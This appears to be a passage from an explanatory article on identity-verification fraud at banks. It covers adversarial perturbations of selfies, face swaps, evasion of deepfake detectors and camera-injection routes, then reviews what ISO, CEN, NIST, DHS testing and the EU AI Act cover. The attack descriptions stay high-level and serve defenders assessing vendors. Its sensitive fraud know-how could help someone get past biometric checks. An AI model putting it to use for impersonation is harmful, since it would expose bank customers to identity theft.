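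The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that nobody uses the method, because a bank might not recognise it. FinCEN says that institutions often discover generated documents when they re-review an account. They might find the portrait in an online gallery of synthetic faces, or notice that two documents disagree. A perturbed selfie shows a real person, so it wouldn't be in such a gallery. An employee who later compared it with the licence would see two different people, but might record an ordinary false match. She would need the original selfie to reveal the perturbation by subtracting one image from the other.

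A bank could look for hints of adversarial perturbation in its own records by taking selfies from confirmed impersonations, compressing or resizing them slightly, and running the match again. An ordinary false match between two similar-looking people should keep roughly the same score, while some perturbations would lose much of their effect and the score would fall. A large fall would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack, and a stable score wouldn't rule one out, because attackers can make perturbations that survive this processing.

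Fraudsters will probably prefer face swaps to perturbed selfies. To use a perturbed selfie in an app, an attacker normally has to replace the camera's output, and someone who can do that can send a face swap showing the victim instead. A perturbed selfie fools only the matching software because it still looks like the attacker, while a face swap may also fool an employee who checks the image. Perturbing a selfie also takes more skill than making a face swap with a commercial tool.

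Small perturbations could be more useful against the other classifiers. A face swap may pass the matcher but fail because a detector flags it as synthetic. The attacker then only needs to change the detector's output. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers with full access to deepfake detectors evaded them, and note that detectors often work poorly on images from generators that weren't in their training data. A bank that can run only one pixel test might therefore learn more by testing the detector than the matcher.

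### What the standards and DHS tests cover

Each standard or testing programme covers a different part of the process, and a good result for one part says little about the others.

| Standard or programme | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing with fakes shown to a camera | Images that bypass the camera |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing whether a system detects injected biometric data | Fakes shown to a real camera |
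| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Error limits for document checks, face matching and presentation attack detection; controls against injection | A maximum miss rate for injected media |
| DHS RIVR | Measured error rates for document checks, face matching and presentation attack detection | Products and versions that DHS has not tested |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires a separate error rate for each type of fake. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification published in late 2024, covers virtual cameras, tampered apps and similar routes. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider stresses that passing a test for one of these kinds of attack doesn't establish protection against the other. He works for a company that sells identity checks, but a bank can easily follow his advice to ask which attacks a laboratory tried, on which platforms and when.

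Haider counts sending doctored images directly to a provider's servers as an injection attack. Tarnbrook's tester delivers altered selfies in the same way, but to measure whether the matcher makes the right decision once an image has got through. An injection test measures whether the system detects that the image didn't come from a genuine camera. A system could detect nearly all injected files and have a very weak matcher, or the reverse. Certificates for both presentation and injection testing therefore don't show how the matcher responds to small pixel changes, unless the laboratory included such images among its attacks.

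A certification scheme that mentions injection attacks may also test for them less thoroughly than a buyer expects. According to Haider, the FIDO Alliance's requirements for face verification address injection, but the published version doesn't require a laboratory to carry out independent injection attacks. A bank should ask whether the evidence consists of measured results or a review of the supplier's documents.

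NIST SP 800-63-4, the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, goes beyond testing and requires identity providers to have the controls against injection described at the start. NIST expresses its limits as error rates, not as a perturbation budget, so robust accuracy at 8/255 alone can't show that a provider meets them. Pixel test results can still help a provider decide how much to rely on the matcher if other controls fail.

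The DHS rally (RIVR) tests products but does not impose duties on banks. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS is extending the rally to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes, which brings the tests closer to the fraud that FinCEN described.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, as well as attacks on its training data. The article doesn't specify a norm, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy, so a provider has to justify its own choice of tests.

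The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary face match at account opening will usually fall outside the Act's biometric category. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Comparing a selfie with the portrait on the applicant's licence fits that exclusion.

A search for duplicate customers is harder to classify because it compares one face with many and does more than confirm a claimed identity. But the Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved. A bank that uses its matcher for both purposes should get legal advice on the search rather than assume the exclusion covers it. It should also check the current consolidated text for amendments and application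 dates, because the duties for high-risk systems start later than some other parts of the Act.
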